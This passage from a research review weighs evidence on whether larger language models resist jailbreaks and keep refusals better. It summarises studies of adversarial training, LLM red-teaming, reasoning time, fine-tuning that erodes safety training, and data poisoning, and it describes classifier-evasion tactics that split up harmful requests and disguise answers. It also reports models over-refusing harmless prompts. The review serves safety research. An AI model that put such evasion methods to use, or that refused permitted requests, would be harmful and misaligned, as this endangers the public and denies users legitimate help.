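Canale reanalyzed the spam results for eight Pythia sizes, using a method registered in advance, to find how much training is needed to reduce attack success to 10 percent without losing much ordinary accuracy. Each quantity in the table grows or shrinks as a power of the number of parameters, N.

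| Quantity | Growth with size | Effect of making the model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples needed | N^−0.42 | 62% fewer |
| Computing for adversarial training | N^0.60 | 4 times as much |
| Computing for pretraining | N^1 | 10 times as much |
| Adversarial training as a share of pretraining | N^−0.40 | 60% lower |

Protecting a larger model takes more compute in total but a smaller share relative to pretraining, falling from about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. Developers still need to do the extra training, because the larger models did not become reliably robust without it.

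The exact exponents are uncertain. To keep compute similar, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest in this comparison for only five. The attacks grew stronger over those rounds, so large models faced strong attacks sooner, which could explain part of their apparent sample efficiency. The models also faced the same kind of attack in training and testing, and the largest had only 2.6 billion parameters.

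Real attackers can use methods that the developer did not train against. When Howe and colleagues slightly altered the attack, larger models kept most of the robustness they had gained from training, while smaller ones kept less. When they altered it more, no model reliably kept its protection. Training on a weak attack also did little to prepare large models for a strong one, and it helped small models more. Scale can help safety training protect against new attacks, but only those fairly similar to the ones in the training data.

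### Who gains more from extra computing?

Attackers can also use more compute by searching longer for an input that works. In the same experiments, attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, whether or not the model had adversarial training. Howe and colleagues therefore asked how much more compute an attacker needs when the defender uses more.

They fixed attack success on the spam task at 2 percent and plotted the attack compute needed to reach it against the defense compute spent on adversarial training. Both axes were logarithmic. If the line has slope s, then

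attack compute = c(N) · (defense compute)ˢ,

where c(N) depends on the size of the model. With a slope of 1, a defender who doubles spending forces the attacker to double spending as well. All the measured slopes were below 1. With an invented slope of 0.5, the attacker could keep up with a doubling by spending only 41 percent more. At any given model size, attackers had the advantage as both sides scaled up.

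However, c(N) increased with model size, which moved the whole line. For the same defense compute, larger models took more compute to attack. A defender could therefore do better by training and protecting a larger model. Howe and colleagues argue that if this shift continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

This forecast is about models much larger than the ones they tested, and it assumes that defenders continue adversarial training. It also depends on attackers using familiar methods, since the slope was even lower for new kinds of attack. Part of the attacker's higher cost comes from running a larger model, which costs more on every attempt. The higher cost is still a barrier, but it won't stop an attacker who has enough money or finds a cheaper method.

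Other attacks may get easier as models get larger. Canale's review of earlier research covers a class of jailbreak that fills a long prompt with examples of bad behavior. Larger models needed fewer examples before they complied. They are better at learning from examples in a prompt, and attackers can exploit that ability.

### Attackers get better models too

Attackers can use language models to devise their attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench tasks. Because safety-trained models often refuse to attack others, the researchers removed the safety training from 22 open models before using them as attackers. The 29 targets, which included models from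 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, kept their safety training.

The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)].

The logit stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent, so an improvement from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than one from 50 to 55 percent. For each target, the researchers then fitted

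logit(attack success rate) = kδ + b.

This gives an S-shaped curve, on which attack success rises as the attacker becomes more capable than the target. The median curve, which leaves out the early Llama models, has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The table applies this curve to an attacker that scores 62 percent, about the same as the strongest attacker in the experiment.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap δ | Predicted share of requests that yield the harmful answer |
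|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |

Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success dropped sharply once a target's score passed the strongest attacker's. The fitted curve accounted for 83 percent of the variation (R² = 0.83) after they excluded four early Llama models. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets also closely matched the results for the closed reasoning models, which were not used in the fit.

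This supports the idea that scale brings safety only while the target stays more capable than its attackers, because the formula contains just the difference between the two. If the attacker's score also rises to 80 percent, the predicted success rate against the strongest target in the table goes back up from 9 to 31 percent.

A model does not become more capable after release, but attackers can switch to newer models. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. A company with a closed model might keep a lead over attackers who rely on open ones. That lead depends on how quickly open models catch up, so making every model larger would not necessarily widen it.

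The researchers also predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models surpass human capability. Their forecast assumes that a human attacker has a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8 percent. Multiple-choice questions are a crude measure of a person's skill at manipulating a model, and people can use AI to help them. In the experiment, attack success correlated most strongly with scores in social sciences such as psychology, which suggests persuasion may matter more than technical knowledge.

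The evidence about attacker capability is stronger than the evidence about target capability. Panfilov and colleagues tested different attackers on the same target, which kept safety training constant, but the targets they compared differed in both safety training and capability. They gave all targets the same safety system prompt but did not retrain them all in the same way, which they judged too expensive and unlike real deployments. More capable targets may have resisted better partly because their developers had given them better safety training.

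The four exceptions support that explanation. Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) resisted attacks much better than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that these models received unusually heavy safety training. Llama 2 also refused many harmless requests in the XSTest results, so at least some of its resistance may have come from refusing too much. Later Llama models were more capable but followed the general curve, which is hard to explain by capability alone.

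### Letting a model reason for longer

Researchers can make a reasoning model more capable by giving it more time to reason, without changing its parameters or safety training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They observed that, without adversarial training, larger pretraining runs had brought little or no robustness, and wanted to know whether more computation while answering would work better.

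More reasoning time helped the model resist attacks when the rules were clear. In some tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a passage that an attacker controlled. In others, it answered questions using a website that contained planted instructions. Attack success fell to nearly zero in many of these tests as reasoning time increased. More reasoning also helped against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, applied to 60 requests that broke OpenAI's rules.

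Forty human red-teamers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level, and the researchers tried each attack at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Attacks from other levels that succeeded | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
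| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The middle three levels were nearly the same. The averages are rough because each comes from only 20 successes. Even at the highest level, an attacker who tried a few dozen times would probably succeed.

Longer reasoning did not help on the test most relevant to refusal. An automated attacker had up to 25 tries to get information related to a harmful request and could adapt after each failure. It consistently succeeded within a few tries, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's rules. The attacker often reworded the request so that the model could answer without breaking the rules, but the grader still judged the answer by the original harmful request.

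If that is right, much of the problem was with the policy. A model can spend longer working out whether a request breaks a rule, but that won't settle a question the rule leaves open. The developer has to decide how much general information the model may give when it could also help someone do harm.

More reasoning did not always help, even on clear tasks. Some attacks got a model, especially o1-mini, to reason less, which made it more vulnerable. In other cases, the model reasoned for an unusually long time and the attack was more likely to work. The researchers think the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

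Longer reasoning also raises general capability, so Zaremba and colleagues considered whether their result was safetywashing. They replied that in earlier work, robustness on similar tests had correlated negatively with capability, which suggests that extra reasoning works differently from extra pretraining. This is a reasonable reply about the mechanism, but a safety score that rises whenever a model reasons longer would still mix safety with capability.

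### Later tests of longer reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, varying the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored 35 percent of the instructions planted in its reading material at the lowest limit and about 75 percent at the highest. Refusal of harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused around 70 percent at every limit.

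Longer reasoning can even cause harm if users can read it. Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for harmful content and found that safety on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percent as the reasoning grew. The risk adds up, as it does with repeated attacks, because each extra token is another chance to reveal something harmful.

Reasoning may make a model more robust only if it is already somewhat robust. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, asked models to classify images that an attacker had altered. Reasoning before answering raised the accuracy of two small models with adversarial training by about ten percentage points each. Two much larger models without that training, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained 5 and 0.5 points, neither of which was significant at the researchers' 1 percent threshold. The larger models had to choose from more labels,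 so their scores are not directly comparable, but their size evidently did not make up for the missing training. The experiment did not test refusal.

Reasoning can help models refuse when the harm is hard to spot. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information from different parts of a long text. With 16,000 tokens of text, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b responded safely 7 percent of the time at low reasoning effort, 60 percent at medium and 76 percent at high. The share of cases in which it failed to identify the harm fell from 72.7 percent at low effort to 13 percent at high effort. At high effort, it failed for another reason in about 11 percent of cases.

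This helps explain why Wu and colleagues saw so little improvement. Their harmful requests were mostly explicit, so the models probably recognized them easily. Longer reasoning can help a model recognize that a request is harmful, but a model that already recognizes the harm may still answer.

A longer reasoning limit doesn't guarantee that a model will use the extra reasoning to consider whether it should help. *RAPO* (2026) finds that as attacks become more complex, reasoning models devote a smaller share of their reasoning to safety and the attacks succeed more often. On one set of attacks, safety took up 27.9 percent of the reasoning when the model refused and 15.7 percent when the attack worked. *RAPO* therefore proposes training models to spend more of their reasoning on safety when a request is more complex.

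### Which experiments kept safety training fixed?

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from differences in safety training.

| Experiment | What changed | Safety training | Effect on resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, plain models | Size | None | No clear trend |
| Ganguli and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Size | Same method, but with a larger scoring model for each larger assistant | Better on one of two measures |
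| Mazeika and colleagues | Size within families | Chosen by each developer | No correlation |
| Howe and colleagues, ordinary classifiers | Size | None | Better on some tasks only |
| Howe and colleagues, adversarial training | Size and amount of training | Similar method, with the amount measured | Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing |
| Panfilov and colleagues, same target | Attacker's capability | Fixed | Worse against stronger attackers |
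| Panfilov and colleagues, different targets | Target's capability | Different for each target | Usually better for more capable targets |
| Zaremba and colleagues | Reasoning time | Fixed | Better under clear rules, little change for adaptively reworded harmful requests |

Larger models without safety training were not reliably harder to attack than smaller ones, but larger models often learned more from each safety training example. These results give little support to the idea that scale alone improves refusal, though scale may still make safety training more effective.

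Mazeika and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with this explanation. Many of their models had received safety training, yet the larger ones in each family were no more robust. Perhaps developers gave different sizes different training, or each family had too few sizes to reveal a modest trend. Or larger models may benefit more than smaller ones from adversarial training but not from ordinary refusal training.

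Researchers could test whether scale improves refusal by giving every size of an open model family the same safety examples and then attacking each one with equal effort. Canale proposes a similar protocol that measures the least safety training needed to meet a target while limiting over-refusal and loss of capability. So far, Canale has applied reduced versions of it to spam classifiers and to traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy, but not to an assistant's refusal of harmful requests.

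## Experiments that add, vary or remove safety training

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues tested both safety training and model size in *Risk Under Pressure*. They used the same attacks, harmful requests and grader throughout, so we can compare the effect of a training stage with that of a larger model.

### Counting the cost of an attack

The attack success rate after ten attempts is the same for a model that complies on the first attempt as for one that complies on the tenth, although the second takes far more work to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measured how many computing operations attackers used as well as how often they succeeded.

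Each attack had up to ten steps per harmful request and stopped once it succeeded. For a budget of λ steps, the researchers calculated

risk(λ) = requests that yielded the harmful answer within λ steps ÷ all requests,

together with C(λ), the average number of operations used per request within those steps. A risk-compute curve shows how risk rises with C as the budget grows. The value of C at which risk first reaches one half is the "compute to 50% risk". A higher figure is better for the defender, and the figure is infinite if the attack never gets that far in ten steps.

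The researchers used three attacks: a white-box attack, an iterative attack in which another language model revises the request after each failure, and a template attack that uses ready-made prompts. They ran each attack ten times on 200 HarmBench requests, and a language model judged the answers.

### One size, four stages of training

Tulu 3 is an open model series built on Llama 3.1. Its eight-billion-parameter model is available as the base model and after each of three successive training stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems.

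| Tulu 3 8B after | White-box attack | Iterative attack | Template attack | Compute to 50% risk, iterative attack (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% | Never reached |
| Preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% | 79.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% | 72.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the iterative attack's success rate, measured as the share of requests that yielded the harmful answer within ten steps, from 100 to 42 percent without adding parameters. The two later training stages reversed more than half of that reduction, although the final model still required more than six times as much computing to break as the base model.

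The pattern was nearly the same on JailbreakBench, a second set of harmful requests, where the iterative attack succeeded on 100, 40, 74 and 78 percent of them at the four stages. The two sets share some requests, so this is not a fully independent check.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewarding correct answers may teach a model to give less weight to refusing. They tested neither explanation. But the last stage trains for capability, and in this case it did not restore resistance to attack and may have weakened it.

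The experiment included no harmless requests, so the fine-tuned model could simply have been refusing too much. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) makes that unlikely. It asked models sensitive and harmless questions about the cultures of 16 countries and measured how much more often they refused the sensitive ones. In Tulu 3 and a related series, OLMo 3, this gap was smallest after supervised fine-tuning and grew with each later stage. Tulu 3 therefore became more reluctant to discuss sensitive subjects but easier to jailbreak.

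### Three sizes of the same assistant

For the effect of size, Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the same attacks on three Qwen2.5 assistants.

| Qwen2.5 size | White-box attack | Iterative attack | Template attack | Compute to 50% risk, white-box | Compute to 50% risk, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 99% | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% | 173.7 | 33.9 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% | 399.7 | 38.9 |

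Making the model about 15 times larger lowered the iterative attack's success rate by two percentage points, whereas supervised fine-tuning in Tulu 3 had lowered it by 58 points.

The computing figures look much better for scale, since the white-box attack cost 20 times as much against the largest model as against the smallest. Much of this is arithmetic. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL operations, so the cost of one step is roughly

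2 · N(target) · L(target) + 2 · N(judge) · L(judge) + 2 · N(attacker) · L(attacker),

where the last term applies only to the iterative attack. The judge and the attacking model stay the same size throughout, but the target's term grows in proportion to its parameters. A larger model would therefore cost more to attack even if it gave in after exactly as many steps.

In the white-box attack, the target model accounts for most of the compute, because each step uses as much compute as about 131 passes through it. At 100 tokens per pass, a step takes about 13 trillion operations for the smallest model and 183 trillion for the largest. The 400 trillion operations needed to reach 50 percent risk in the largest model therefore equal only about two steps.

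In the iterative attack, by contrast, most of the increase in computation must come from extra steps. Each step calls the target once, for an answer of perhaps 250 tokens, so the larger model adds only about 3 trillion operations per step, but the total rose by 23 trillion. The attack therefore took slightly more steps against the larger model, though by the tenth step it had succeeded almost as often as against the smaller one.

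The extra computation is a minor obstacle in practice, since a white-box run against all 200 requests took three to ten hours on a single graphics processor.

This is good evidence that training matters more than size, at least up to seven billion parameters, but weaker evidence that size has no effect. The iterative attack succeeded 97 to 99 percent of the time, too often to reveal small differences between the models, and the white-box attack became less successful as size grew. Larger Qwen2.5 assistants also refused more of the plain harmful requests in Howe and colleagues' tests, though their training may have differed.

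*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) also reports no consistent relationship between model size and safety. In most open model families, larger models tended to be more vulnerable to attack. Of two Ministral 3 models with 14 billion parameters each, the one trained to follow general instructions was consistently safer than the one trained for reasoning.

### When extra safety training misses

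Safety training can make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training cut the iterative attack's success rate from 98 to 75 percent and the template attack's only from 86 to 83 percent, but it raised the white-box attack's from 36 to 67 percent. The white-box attack's success rate also rose on JailbreakBench.

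The researchers attribute this to the extra training data, which consisted of attacks written in ordinary language, whereas the white-box attack finds inputs of a different kind. This resembles the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described, which could explain why the extra training did not make the model safer against this attack, but not why it made the model more vulnerable.

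Under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50 percent risk also varied about fivefold between categories of harm. Harassment took the most and cybercrime the least. This may be because safety datasets cover some kinds of harm several times as heavily as others. An overall score can therefore improve while the most dangerous category stays easy to exploit.

### How many safety examples does a model need?

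A few hundred safety examples can change how a model handles plain harmful requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of which showed a refusal. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 examples made its answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful.

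With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model wrongly treated more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts as dangerous. Models whose safety examples were phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models whose examples were phrased as instructions.

Meta found a similar pattern as it added safety data to the training mix for *Llama 2* (2023). The average safety score rose, the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared and helpfulness stayed about the same. False refusals became more common, but even with all of the safety data they occurred on only about 0.05 percent of ordinary prompts. They were much more common on borderline prompts, which fits Llama 2's poor record on XSTest.

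Newer experiments also find that the benefit levels off quickly. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), increasing the safety data for a Llama 3.1 model from 600 to 1,800 examples cut unsafe answers from 2.75 to 0.70 percent, with little improvement beyond 1,000 examples. Over-refusal stayed between 11 and 13 percent.

The content of safety examples can matter more than their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. When the example answers were bare refusals, 256 examples cut compliance with harmful requests to 2 or 3 percent. More examples could lower that rate only slightly, but they kept reducing the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered, from 48 percent after 256 examples to 16 percent after 2,048.

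When the example answers gave only the reason for declining, without the refusal statement, the model still answered 71 percent of those harmless prompts after 1,024 examples. Its rate of compliance with harmful requests stayed in the low single digits, in percent. Learning why a request is harmful seems to help a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas stock refusals mostly teach it to refuse.

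The order of the examples also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* trained Qwen3 8B on preference data both in the standard way and in stages. On unfamiliar tests, 58.5 percent of responses were harmful after standard training, compared with 24.4 percent after staged training, which used half the data and gave the same accuracy on ordinary tasks. If developers can more than halve harmful responses by reorganizing their data, the number of examples is a poor measure of how much effort they have put into safety.

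### Do larger models need less safety data?

Bianchi and colleagues obtained similar results with LLaMA 13B, but they did not study whether the amount of safety data a model needs depends on its size. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe. It was also harder to keep the smaller model from refusing harmless requests.

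This is among the best evidence that scale and safety training work together, because it concerns actual refusal and the developer controlled the training at both sizes, but it is only one comparison between two sizes.

Smaller studies have found similar results. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) fine-tuned models on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 safety examples in which the model reflects on the request before refusing. After this training, larger models in the same family made fewer false refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters and reports that the larger ones became much better at classifying content as safe or unsafe after the same kind of post-training.

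Refusal training therefore seems to follow the same pattern as adversarial training on classifiers, where larger models learned more from each example.

### What safety training costs in capability

Safety training takes money and staff time, and it can also make a model worse at other tasks. Researchers call this the alignment tax or safety tax. For reasoning models, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change in reasoning performance as

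Δ = performance after safety training − performance before.

If Δ is negative, the size of the drop is the tax.

Bianchi and colleagues found that safety training caused almost no loss of general ability. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B's scores on three standard tests of reading and common sense each changed by less than half a percentage point. Others have found larger losses. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two released assistants further safety training, which reduced their compliance with harmful requests from 6 or 7 percent to zero. The table shows the assistants' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

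| Model | As released | After 256 safety examples | After about 10,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 74.0% | 73.7% |

With the same data, Llama lost more than five points and Qwen less than one. Both models reached zero with 256 examples, so the other 10,000 or so produced no measurable improvement on this test and made Llama lose another three points. Bianchi and colleagues mixed their safety examples with at least ten times as many ordinary ones, which may be why their model lost so little.

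Reasoning models seem to be at greater risk of losing capability through safety training. An earlier study found that safety training with written reasoning improved some reasoning scores. *Safety Tax* (2025) tested the same dataset, along with one of direct refusals, and found instead that the models became safer but reasoned less accurately. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing remedies reduce this loss but still leave a slight one.

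Those remedies include using shorter reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews them and also describes the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning on written reasoning can severely damage safety.

Larger models may lose less capability from safety training, as well as needing less data for it. In the earlier research that Canale reviews, reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the test scores of models with fewer than about ten billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. These are old models from one developer, and the training aimed at helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

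### Teaching a model the rules

Training on examples leaves the model to work out the developer's policy for itself. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a more direct method, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. It has four steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it harmful and borderline requests together with the relevant safety rules, and collect answers in which its reasoning refers to those rules. A second model with access to the rules filters out poor answers.
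3. They remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them unprompted.
4. They use reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning, with a reward model that can read the rules.

The resulting model, o1, was better than GPT-4o at both refusing jailbreak prompts and answering harmless XSTest prompts, so the improvement did not come only from refusing more readily. OpenAI calls this an example of using capability gains to improve safety.

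That description is fair, but it does not mean that capability was enough. The developers started with a capable reasoning model and still had to teach it the rules. The method does need a model that can reason about written rules, and a weaker model would probably benefit less from it. The published comparison can't show how much general reasoning ability and safety training each contributed, because o1 differed from GPT-4o in both.

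### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025, OpenAI changed the goal of its safety training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that making models either comply fully or refuse outright leaves them too sensitive to how users phrase their requests. In their example, two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutral one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

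Their alternative, called safe completion, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. A model can answer in full, give only general information that stays within the safety rules, or decline and suggest something safer. In reinforcement learning, each answer earns the reward

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suggesting a useful alternative counts as helpful.

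In an invented example, a dangerous full answer might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would receive 0.1, and a safe general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would receive 0.6. Under a reward for correct refusal, the curt refusal would have received the maximum.

Yuan and colleagues then ran a controlled comparison, which is rare in this field. They trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Its unsafe answers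 tended to be less harmful.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy largely agreed. They judged 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30 percent. Their agreement matters because an automated grader that applied OpenAI's new rules might have favored the new training. OpenAI had also loosened its rules on illicit behavior, which now forbid answers that would meaningfully help someone do harm but permit some general information that its models previously had to refuse.

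The company's released models showed larger gains. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points more often on malicious ones. In a separate test on biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. But GPT-5 Thinking was also more capable than o3 and differed from it in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence for the training method. Both models in that pair had the same pretraining, so scale cannot explain the difference between them.

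Safe completions make the refusal rate much harder to interpret. Suppose two models receive the same 100 dual-use requests. The first refuses 60 and answers 40 in full, and 20 of its answers are dangerous. The second refuses 10 and gives general information for the other 90, and 5 of its answers are dangerous. A test that counts refusals would rank the first model as safer, even though it gave four times as many dangerous answers.

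Other developers and researchers are also moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to offer explanations and safer alternatives instead. A lower refusal rate in a newer generation of models may therefore reflect a change of policy.

### How easily refusal comes undone

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant on their own data, for instance to make it better at customer service. This can undo much of its safety training even when the data contains nothing harmful.

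Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, along with the versions they had given extra safety training, on about a hundred ordinary instructions. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0–7 percent to roughly 60–86 percent. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell by three to five points for Qwen and about 14 to 16 for Llama, far less than the drop in refusal.

Extra safety training gave little protection against later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the Llama model trained on about 10,000 additional safety examples refused somewhat more harmful requests than the one trained on 256, but it still complied with most of them. A form of fine-tuning that changes far fewer parameters prevented most of the damage when there was little new data, but it became less protective as the amount of data grew.

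The models could still recognize harmful requests. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97 percent of its original preference for refusing over complying. Retraining on ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero. Fine-tuning seems to break the link between recognizing harm and refusing, which fits the earlier evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

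Developers can make refusal more likely to survive later fine-tuning. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that models stayed safer if they had first learned from a larger safety dataset, and if that dataset was less similar to the later fine-tuning data. *DataRx* (2026) finds that mixing safety examples into the later fine-tuning also helps, but over-refusal generally rises too. In some cases, a higher proportion of safety data made the models less safe, possibly because the examples were noisy or covered too few kinds of harm.

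Deliberate removal is harder to prevent. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against several kinds of modification. They counted only modifications that lowered a model's score on a capability test by no more than a tenth, since a model that is no longer useful poses little threat. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully a model helps with harmful requests, every model, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with special defenses, scored above 0.74 after the most effective modification.

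### Do larger models keep refusal better?

There is little sign that larger models are better at retaining refusal after fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds that refusal collapsed after fine-tuning in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters much as it did in smaller models, and concludes that scale alone does not prevent this. Guo and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters and leave open whether much larger ones lose refusal as easily.

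The broadest comparison suggests that larger models may lose refusal faster. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data containing a small fraction of harmful examples. The larger models generally learned the harmful behavior faster. They learn more from each example, whether it is a harmful example or a safety example.

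Part of this trend may reflect capability. The scoring system gave higher scores to harmful answers that were specific and convincing, so a large model could score higher than a small one even if both had become equally willing to help. Bowen and colleagues subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning, but this doesn't remove the effect of capability, because the earlier score of a model that refused doesn't measure how good its harmful answers would have been.

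Google's Gemma 2 series was an exception to the trend, since its larger models appeared to be less susceptible. Post-training also had inconsistent effects in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, where the difference in resistance between base models and their post-trained versions ran in opposite directions in Llama 3 and Qwen3. How well a model keeps its refusals apparently depends on details of how it was trained, not just on its size or whether it had safety training.

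## Safeguards outside the model and in its pretraining data

Fine-tuning can remove refusal because a model's refusals depend on the same parameters as the rest of its behavior. A classifier that runs beside the model has its own parameters, so a developer can add, retrain or disable it without changing the model. Refusal can therefore change a great deal with no change in scale. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, which changes the information the model contains rather than the requests it refuses.

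### How a classifier changes what users receive

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off partway through. Each one scores how likely the text is to be harmful and blocks anything above a threshold. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model complies and the classifiers miss it:

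P(harmful answer) = P(model complies) × P(classifiers miss it | model complies).

Safety training lowers the first factor and classifiers lower the second. A product can therefore block nearly all jailbreaks even if the model inside it would comply with most of them.

Classifiers can also add to over-refusal, since they sometimes block harmless requests that the model would have answered. Raising the threshold for blocking lets through more harmless requests but also more harmful ones, as it does with a model's own cut-off for refusal. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error.

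This protection works only where the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can simply run it without the classifiers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), from Anthropic, describes input and output classifiers based on a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. The list mainly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used language models to generate a large set of artificial conversations from the list, some harmful and some harmless, and trained smaller language models to tell them apart. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the list and generate new training data.

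In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86 percent succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its own safety training, and 4.4 percent succeeded when classifiers were added. By the formula above, the classifiers missed about one in 20 of the harmful answers the model would have given (0.044 / 0.86 ≈ 0.05).

The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes these increases as large enough to limit the classifiers' practical use, and presents a redesigned system.

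Further testing had also revealed two weaknesses. Some attacks hid harmful information from the input classifier by scattering it through a longer text. Others disguised the answer so that the output classifier could not recognize it without seeing the request. These attacks also made the model perform worse, though how much worse depended on the attack. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but scored 49 and 32.3 percent under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer.

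Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This was more secure but took 50 percent more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which reads everything and passes only suspicious conversations, about a tenth of the traffic, to the larger one.

The biggest saving came from a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's own activations. For each token t, it calculates

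p = σ(w · h + b),

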